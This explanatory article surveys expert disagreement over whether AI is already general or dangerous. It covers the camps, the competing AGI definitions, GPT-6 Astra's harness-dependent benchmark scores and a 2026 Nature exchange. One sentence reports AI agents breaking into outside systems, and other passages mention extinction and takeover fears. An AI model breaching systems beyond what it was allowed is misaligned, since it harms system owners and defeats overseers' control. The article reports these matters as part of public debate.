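# "Already cooked" or "not yet capable": why AI experts disagree about present AI, and how their positions relate to timelines

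## What "already cooked" and "not yet capable" mean, and who says them

AI researchers disagree about how capable present AI systems are and how much to fear them. Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies make them by training a very large network to predict text, then training it further to be useful. They now also run these models as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some people conclude that AI has already reached human-level intelligence, or that humanity is already doomed, while others think the models still lack something essential.

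The slang for the first attitude is "we're cooked", and the second can be summarized as "not yet capable". Both phrases are too imprecise to argue with, because each can stand for several claims, and two people who use the same phrase may agree on little.

### Three ways to hear "cooked"

Merriam-Webster's slang entry for *cooked* defines the word as "having achieved a state of failure; being doomed", and adds that the misfortune may be irreversible. The usage dates back to at least 1848, and the entry quotes a speaker in a London newspaper that year who "thought I was cooked once though". According to World Wide Words, a site on the history of English, it is probably short for "to cook someone's goose", meaning to spoil someone's plans.

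"We're cooked", said about AI, therefore means that we are beyond saving. The hosts of Signs Radio used the word this way when they added "are we cooked?" to the title of their podcast episode *AI 2027*. They were discussing a cautionary forecast, also called "AI 2027", and wanted to know whether humanity is headed for annihilation.

"AI is cooked" means something different from "we are cooked". Merriam-Webster's main entry for *cooked* includes the senses "washed-up, ruined" and "no longer functioning", with the example "My phone is cooked". In these senses, "AI is cooked" means that AI has failed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, used the word this way in 2025, after Apple researchers reported that then-current models broke down on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. At the top of *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he wrote, "LLM 'reasoning' is so cooked".

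"Cooked" once meant that dinner was ready, as Mental Floss notes, and someone who knows only that sense could take "AI is already cooked" to mean that AI is finished, and so that human-level AI is here. Current slang gives this reading little support. The word is "almost always negative", according to Daily Dot's *In a bad situation?*, and people who want to praise someone say "you're cooking". Still, a newcomer can take the phrase to mean that AI has succeeded, that AI is doomed, or that everyone else is doomed.

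"Not yet capable" is plainer English, but it doesn't specify what the systems can't do. "Yet" is also ambiguous. One speaker means that the next few models will be able to do it, while another means that no LLM ever will, however large, and that someone must first invent a different kind of AI.

### AGI, superintelligence, timelines and p(doom)

Four terms come up constantly in the dispute, and people use all of them loosely.

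Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's. There is no agreed standard for how broad those abilities must be, or how good the AI must be at each task. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* calls AGI "a slippery concept" and says it is commonly understood as technology that can do whatever humans can do, and better. Marcus requires both human adaptiveness and machine reliability, so a system that makes arithmetic mistakes would not qualify, even though people make them too. Whether AGI has already arrived depends heavily on which of these thresholds a speaker has in mind.

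Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many people treat AGI as the stage before it. One feared route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build even better ones.

A timeline is a person's forecast of when AI will reach a particular milestone. It may be a single date or probabilities spread over many dates, and someone with "short timelines" expects the milestone soon. The milestone matters as much as the date. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2050 has two timelines, and a headline that quotes only one can make that person seem to have short or long timelines, depending on which it quotes.

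P(doom), written in the mathematical notation for a probability, is a person's best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The meaning of "doom" varies with the speaker. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who give the same percentage may therefore be worried about quite different events. The number may also come without a deadline, in which case it doesn't indicate the speaker's timeline. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has offered such numbers himself, told CNN that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess".

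### Five questions inside two slogans

With these terms in hand, it is possible to pull the slogans apart. At least five questions hide inside them:

1. What can current AI systems do?
2. What level of ability would count as general intelligence?
3. When will AI reach that level?
4. How fast will society change as a result?
5. Will humans stay in control?

"We're cooked" is an answer to the question about control, but it also tends to imply views about ability and dates, since few people say it about a machine they think is weak and far off. "Not yet capable" is an answer about current systems, but listeners readily infer from it that capable AI is far off and the danger is low. These inferences are unreliable because a person can answer each question independently of the others.

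In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but wrote that it did not mean AGI had arrived. He thinks highly of what AI can do with a gifted human guiding it, but has a strict standard for what counts as AGI.

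Someone can likewise think smarter-than-human AI would be dangerous without expecting it soon. In *The Problem* (2024), research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, predict that if someone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. Because the prediction is conditional, a reader could accept it and still expect no such AI before 2060. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told Obsolete that the case for worry "isn't about imminence".

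The one real dependency in the list is that a forecast of AGI needs a threshold for what counts as AGI, so someone without a threshold cannot give a meaningful date. But two people can agree on the threshold and still differ by decades on when AI will reach it. And someone who thinks AGI is already here can still expect offices, hospitals and courts to take a generation to change, because diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention into everyday use, can be slow.

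Other writers divide the subject differently. *AI speculation*, a short personal essay, uses five axes. They include whether AGI is near or far and whether the "takeoff" from AGI to superintelligence would be slow or fast, along with a moral axis and a political one. None of the five covers what present systems can do, where much of the disagreement starts. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sort opinion into three bodies of thought, whose main differences include the expected pace of progress and the feasibility of control. They concede that the boundaries are blurry and that many experts hedge between the three.

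### The camps and what they call each other

The public debate has nonetheless produced recognisable groups. Justen points out in *A guide to the AI tribes* that views vary a good deal within each group, so membership is at best a rough guide to what someone believes.

The people who warn of catastrophe include Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who founded MIRI and has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. They also include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on the neural networks underneath today's AI. Some warnings come from inside the companies. Fortune (2026) reported that a post by Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, drew more than 150 million views within days that September. Journalists and opponents call these people "doomers".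 Many of them would rather be known as AI safety advocates.

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, oppose restraints on it, and see regulation as the main threat. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the best known, and David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", is another. According to eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the camps by the news agency AFP, they describe their opponents as a well-financed doomsday "cult" and as a front for companies that want to use rules to crush their rivals. "Booster" is a looser word for much the same people and often covers anyone enthusiastic about AI.

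A capability sceptic doubts that current AI is as capable, or as close to human level, as others claim. Marcus is the usual example. He would like to see AGI but thinks LLMs are the wrong way to get there. At an event in December 2025, he called them a "dress rehearsal" for AGI (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025).

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, go further and reject the idea of AGI itself. People often place them in the "AI ethics" camp. According to Obsolete, members of that camp favour regulation, as the doomers do, but tend to think that others have overstated the speed of progress. They have often dismissed AGI as science fiction or as a scam that distracts from present harms. O'Sullivan (2025) takes a similar position in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describing the inevitability of superintelligence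 as a story promoted by technology's "prophets", who cast themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it.

Finally, some experts expect slow change, above all the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025) uses "normal" for technologies as important as electricity and the internet, so the word does not mean minor. They offer the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it. In a set of slides with the same title, based on the joint work, Narayanan says the transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

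The camps describe their worries in different terms. The essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* observes that one talks about safety, another about ethics or integrity, and others about security or economics. A reader who treats "AI safety" and "AI ethics" as synonyms will mistakenly put Yudkowsky and Bender in the same camp.

### Where the press puts Yann LeCun

Newspapers often arrange these people along a single line. AFP's guide puts doomers at one end and accelerationists, under the heading "Build, build, build", at the other. Between them are the cautious, who are all large companies (OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon). The line mostly sorts people by how they feel about AI's advance. It doesn't show how advanced they think AI is, and it leaves out Marcus, Bender, Hanna, Narayanan and Kapoor.

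Yann LeCun does appear, and his case shows what goes wrong. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, spent years running AI research at Meta, and now leads his own company, AMI Labs. He has long dismissed warnings of existential danger, so AFP lists him at the end of its "Build, build, build" section, just after Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips. An older forum post, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, also puts him next to Andreessen among the "boosters", who believe that AI can "save the world".

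This is a fair report of his views on risk. LeCun is a risk sceptic, someone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. When Forlini raised recent cases of AI agents breaking into outside systems, LeCun blamed badly designed containment.

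But unlike the people near him on the line, he does not think highly of current AI. In July 2026 he argued that LLMs are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. AMI Labs exists to build "world models" instead, which are meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes the venture as a bet against the rest of the industry.

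In Seoul that October, LeCun said that AI taking over the world is science fiction and that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. According to the Korean report of the event, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he also said that, outside mathematics and software development, today's AI does little more than reproduce knowledge people have already accumulated. He expects AI to advance gradually, field by field. He also opposes calls to slow it down, which is the one opinion here that he clearly shares with the accelerationists.

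Marcus would be just as hard to place, for the opposite reason. He agrees with LeCun that LLMs will not lead to AGI, yet he is "deeply concerned about current AI", partly because nobody can reliably make these models behave as intended. He would not trust such a system with the world's infrastructure because it is not good enough.

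## How definitions of general intelligence decide whether AI is already there

Marcus says that AGI has not arrived, while Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, says that it has. There are many standards for AGI, and the two men are judging the same models by different ones.

Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technology. He meant systems that rival the human brain and can take a person's place in almost any industrial or military operation. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) reports that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, came up with the same phrase independently in 2001. Legg has since co-written three attempts to define the idea precisely, and each measures something different.

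### Legg and Hutter's formula

The earliest and most abstract of these attempts is a 2007 paper Legg wrote with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* collects psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, summarizes them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expresses that summary mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that reacts to those actions with an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the coin game is the environment and the money is the reward. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test fits this mould. An agent's intelligence is then:

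Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ(π) (upsilon) is its score for "universal intelligence".
- μ (mu) is a single environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
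- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets in the sum. Every extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Giving simple environments more weight also builds in Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

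Under the formula, an agent scores higher by adapting to many environments than by excelling at one. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, gets a very high V for chess, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue scores low everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked before.

However, we can't use the formula to find out whether AGI is here. K is uncomputable, so no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. The scale also doesn't specify a human level. Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would score well, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. They left the search for a practical test to later research.

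### Two definitions based on work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Under this definition, what goes on inside the system doesn't matter. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), a Google DeepMind team that included Legg, count that as a strength in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. But they also note that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that law or custom might keep a system from doing a job it is capable of, so its economic value would never show up.

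The charter doesn't specify how much work counts as "most", or whether physical work is included. Morris and colleagues suspect it isn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI more loosely, as systems that are "generally smarter than humans".

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future of AI, needed something that a panel could actually judge. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

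- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (as professionals performed in 2025) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is far more precise than the charter's and far harder to meet. A system fails if it falls short in even one occupation. No human could pass, since nobody ranks in the top tenth of tax lawyers, translators, actuaries and software engineers at once. The panel's forecasts, which centre on about 2050, are for this milestone, not for AGI in any weaker sense.

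### Breadth, depth and the claim that AGI arrived in 2023

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine existing definitions and concluded that people were mixing up two separate scales. Generality is breadth, the range of tasks a system can handle. Performance is depth, or how well it does each of them compared with people. They divided performance into levels:

| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
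|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

"Skilled" means that a model's English prose is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The tasks must include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but neither physical tasks nor consciousness is required. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging overall, although already Competent at short essays and simple coding.

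That same year Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared that AGI had already arrived. They meant that the models of the time were general, able to discuss a huge range of topics, work in many languages and pick up a new task from a few examples, without separate training for each. The models still made plenty of mistakes, but Agüera y Arcas treats mistakes as a matter of how well a model performs, not how general it is. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He reasons that predicting the next word well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that learns to do it can also do many other tasks.

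Morris and colleagues agree that generality is essential but also require skill. If a model can write code or do mathematics but isn't reliably correct, they don't think it performs well enough yet. Still, they placed the 2023 claim on their grid, at Emerging, and OpenAI's charter definition three levels higher, at Virtuoso. Two people could therefore have agreed about everything GPT-4 could do and still have disagreed about whether it was AGI. A 2026 exchange in *Nature* concerned whether such disputes are merely about words.

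Some researchers want more than either scale measures. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to train on the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person, have read far less, and learn and reason much better. On that view, a model could match people at every task and still fall short because it needed so much data to do so.

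The meaning of "AGI" has also become more demanding. Early proponents of the term, including Ben Goertzel, expected machines to reach human level and then pass into a further stage, which they called artificial superintelligence. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Agüera y Arcas now finds that many people who say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious. OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans" and the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold are both closer to this newer meaning, because each requires more than one ordinary person can do. Anyone who uses "AGI" in the newer sense will find the 2023 claim absurd.

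### A score out of 100

"Most cognitive tasks" is hard to check without a list of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose more than thirty authors include both Bengio and Marcus, supplies one. It defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The paper tests ten broad abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists have built up from a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

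They graded two models, both now out of date:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
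| Total | 27% | 57% |

The most striking result is that both models scored zero on memory storage. Neither could learn something in one conversation and still know it later, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. Developers work around this by giving a model enormous amounts of text at once or letting it search for what it needs. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is.

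The total score can mislead. The paper acknowledges that equal weighting is only one of many options, and a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on memory storage, which would leave it badly impaired. The standard is also one proficient adult, not everyone's combined expertise, so a perfect score would not imply that AI could run the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave economic measures out of their definition. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly considered counting a system as AGI once it could generate $100 billion in profit, but a product can earn billions without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone does.

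Burnell and colleagues, who also include Legg, list a different ten abilities, among them attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing what you know). They would report a profile of strengths and weaknesses instead of a total, and compare AI with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. This is an easier standard than the "skilled adults" in the same company's 2023 levels. They have not yet graded a model this way because they judge existing benchmarks inadequate, with large gaps in their coverage of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

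### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Five months earlier, he had said he was "70 to 80% there", according to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*. At the time, he expected an uneven AGI that could handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

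Jensen Huang of Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, said a few days later that "AGI has arrived". He had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman, before Astra existed, that AI had achieved AGI. His standard then was modest: an AI agent had only to make an app that went viral and reached a value of a billion dollars, even if it soon faded. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

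Much of the excitement about Astra came from a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and win. The foundation first tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. The best score among the earlier AI models listed by R&D World was 0.5%.

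Astra's score depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In one run with that harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

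OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for the company's previous model, with a footnote about changed settings. But TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

It is unclear which harness to trust. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, tools included, because that is what people will use. They admit this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

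ARC Prize regards AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It called Astra a step change but said, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games Astra played have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike the real world. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit internal models of the world, was pleased that Astra wrote such models in symbols as it played. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that nobody yet knew how robust this ability was, and expected trouble with open-ended tasks.

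In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, was more sceptical. He was confident that someone could find a trivial task that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. He also said that ARC-AGI-3 covers only one part of general intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

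Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticised the definitions. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the definition in OpenAI's charter contains a value judgement. "Smarter than humans" is also unclear until someone specifies which humans, at which tasks and with which tools. She doesn't accept that Astra is AGI, because "there is no sufficiently stable definition" to judge it by. This is a good objection to Brockman's announcement, but without a stable definition, nobody can show that Astra falls short of AGI either.

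OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and "very poorly defined", according to Information Age. His new principles for the company, published that April, also emphasized AGI less than the 2018 charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Remarks like Altman's add to the suspicion that companies define AGI to suit their business.

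### Astra against each definition

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: universal intelligence | Cannot be determined | Nobody can compute the score, and the scale has no human-level mark |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: generality | Met | They thought the weaker models of 2023 already qualified |
| Morris and colleagues: Emerging | Met | ChatGPT was already at this level in 2023 |
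| Morris and colleagues: Competent | Cannot be determined | No agreed set of tests covers most cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% | Cannot be determined | There appears to be no published score for Astra |
| OpenAI's charter: most valuable work | Cannot be determined | OpenAI reported no result on its own test of such work |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently | Cannot be determined | The games sample only a few kinds of skill |
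| Forecasting Research Institute: beats top professionals everywhere | Not met | One weak occupation is enough to fail, and Astra's scores on office work suggest several |

The two definitions that Astra clearly meets are the ones that ask for the least skill.

The "not met" is an inference, but a fairly safe one. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, and 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks, according to the company's launch figures. Those figures include no human scores, so they don't show directly how Astra ranks against professionals. Still, it would be surprising if a system with such gaps beat the top tenth in every desk job.

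It is less clear whether Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter. The obvious evidence would be GDPval, the company's test of AI on real professional tasks, but OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). If physical work counts, Astra surely fails. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd applied the charter to the models of early 2026 and concluded that they did not meet it, because employers would have to prefer an AI for "almost any" job, which is a stricter standard than the charter's "most".

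Memory storage is the most likely obstacle on the Hendrycks list. Astra can keep notes during long coding sessions and search its earlier work, which helps in practice, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably treat this as another contortion because the model itself has learned nothing. Because they wrote their tasks so that anyone could grade a model by hand, Astra's missing score is due more to a lack of testing than to a vague definition.

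Nobody seems to have put later models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, through this exercise either. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. That November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its AI scores from the 2025 table. Marcus's judgment that the Riemann proof did not amount to AGI concerned one achievement, not a full list of abilities.

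The consultancy Forrester is among those who think a stated definition of AGI has been met. It published its own definition thirteen months before Astra, and announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) that Astra satisfied it. Forrester was referring to the first of four stages, in which AI is effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. AI at that stage would not count as general under most of the other definitions here.

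### Do the thresholds keep moving?

Forrester deliberately kept its old definition, complaining that the industry keeps extending the term. Capability sceptics often face a similar objection, that whenever a machine passes a test, they say the test never mattered. Musser reports that the field did redraw the line between human and machine after chess, Go and chatbots, each time keeping the two apart. ARC-AGI-3 is the third test in its series, and its makers are already planning a successor. They had also expected people to keep solving new games in fewer actions than AI, but Astra proved them wrong. To someone who thinks AGI is here, repeatedly changing the standard looks like a refusal to accept any evidence.

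The usual reply is that the old tests were poor proxies. People assumed that playing chess brilliantly required general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it doesn't. Legg and Hutter observed that if the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Morris and colleagues note that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, turned out to show how easy people are to fool. The grid puzzles of the original ARC-AGI raised similar doubts. "It's so specific and weird", the Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht said in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025).

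A person can mean the same thing by "general intelligence" for thirty years while discarding one test of it after another. Legg and Hutter drew an analogy with randomness. If you define a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of statistical tests, someone can construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passes them all. The sensible response is to look for better tests and keep the same idea of randomness.

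The reply is convincing when people state a test's limits beforehand. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Marcus also set out his criteria early. In 2022 he listed five tasks for an AGI, including understanding a novel, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Astra can't do the kitchen task because it has no way to cook. The reply is much weaker when a critic finds a test's flaw only after a machine has passed it. A sceptic who considers every test a proxy should still be willing to name a result that would count as evidence of general intelligence.

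Thresholds for AGI have moved down as well as up. According to Science News, the term originally meant a machine that could do any human task, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics lagged, most of the field narrowed the definition to tasks a person can do at a computer, and later to only the economically valuable ones. Astra cannot fix a car, so Brockman's "AGI era" relies on this narrower meaning.

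Todd would prefer that people name the ability they mean, such as automating AI research or doing most remote work for no more than a skilled human costs. Todd reserves "AGI" for a system that can do nearly everything people can, because such a system would act less like a tool and more like an addition to the workforce. Todd worries that announcing AGI too early would lead people to see that little has changed and conclude that AGI was never a big deal.

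## Whether the dispute is about words: the 2026 exchange in Nature

Because so many definitions of AGI are in use, people who disagree about its arrival are sometimes disagreeing only about the word. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), this was true of the 2023 dispute over whether an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI. Philosophers have a way to check whether a dispute is about more than a word, and an exchange that began in *Nature* in February 2026 is a good case for trying it.

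### Banning the contested word

The test comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) described a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some word means. He borrows an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. People have nothing left to argue about once they notice that the phrase has two meanings.

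James's solution relies on definitions, and people are often bad at defining their own words. Chalmers therefore suggests a "method of elimination", in which both sides stop using the contested word and its synonyms and try to state what they disagree about. If they can, and the new disagreement isn't about a word either, the original dispute was at least partly about the world. If they can't, it was probably verbal. People who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to dispute without the word "planet", since they agree about Pluto's size and orbit. But people who argue over free will may still disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible for what they do.

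Many disputes turn out to be partly verbal. Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is arguing, because one pair of people can disagree about a sentence over facts and another pair can disagree about the same sentence only over usage. As an exception, Chalmers allows that some concepts may be so basic that no other words express them, and then people could have a real disagreement that they can't state without the banned word.

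A dispute about a word can still matter. Courts have to decide what counts as murder, and it makes a practical difference whether a community calls something torture. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) describes a common kind of dispute called metalinguistic negotiation, in which people seem to be arguing about a thing but are really arguing about how to use a word for it. In one example, two cooks agree about how a chili tastes but disagree about whether to call it spicy. The word matters to them because cooks who agree that a dish is spicy tend to stop adding spice. Another example is a sports radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Everyone knew how fast he was, so the argument was probably about who deserves that kind of recognition.

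### The argument that general intelligence is already here

The *Nature* exchange started with a comment article by four researchers at the University of California San Diego: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on both data science and philosophy. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered that "the evidence is clear". They began with a common informal definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Their argument, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and summarized for the university by Erika Johnson, goes roughly like this:

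1. General intelligence has no sharp threshold, and any exact line would be arbitrary. We can still recognise clear cases. Humans have it, and a pocket calculator doesn't. What counts is breadth across many domains and real depth within them.
2. We shouldn't demand more of machines than of people. No human is free of error or good at everything, so general intelligence can't require perfection or universal mastery. It doesn't require a human-like brain or superhuman ability either.
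3. We judge other people by what they do. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head to verify that understanding is there. We infer it from conversation and problem-solving, and although no single test is decisive, the evidence accumulates.
4. The same kind of evidence exists for current models. The article sorts it into three tiers: ordinary conversation, expert performance (such as gold-medal results in mathematics olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields), and revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. Models had reached the first two tiers by early 2026.
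5. If we accept the inference for people, we should accept it for models too.

This reasoning is called inference to the best explanation, in which we believe whichever hypothesis would best account for what we observe. Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". For the conversational tier, other researchers at the same university ran a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

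Chen and his co-authors also answered the usual objections. Philosophers quickly challenged their answers in comments on two philosophy blogs, Daily Nous and Leiter Reports (on the post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*).

The authors concede that models don't form goals of their own. Even a coding agent typically waits for someone to give it a task. But they compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked, and conclude that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Will Conner replied on Daily Nous that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations, and that the comparison doesn't show otherwise. A commenter on Leiter Reports added that in a truly novel situation nobody has specified the task, so a system that can't work out what is worth doing will be stuck.

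On embodiment, Chen and colleagues point out that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They suspect critics of an anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story notes that the article itself defines general intelligence by what humans can do, and some human cognitive tasks involve moving a body, so counting them is hardly a bias. Chen and colleagues could solve this problem by limiting the definition to tasks that need no body, as most of the field now does.

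Critics such as LeCun say that LLMs lack a world model. The authors respond that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, and that LLMs can do this. Ali Hasan objects that this ignores the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. In that thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules to produce replies that read like a native speaker's. Searle concluded that a system can give all the right answers without understanding any of them.

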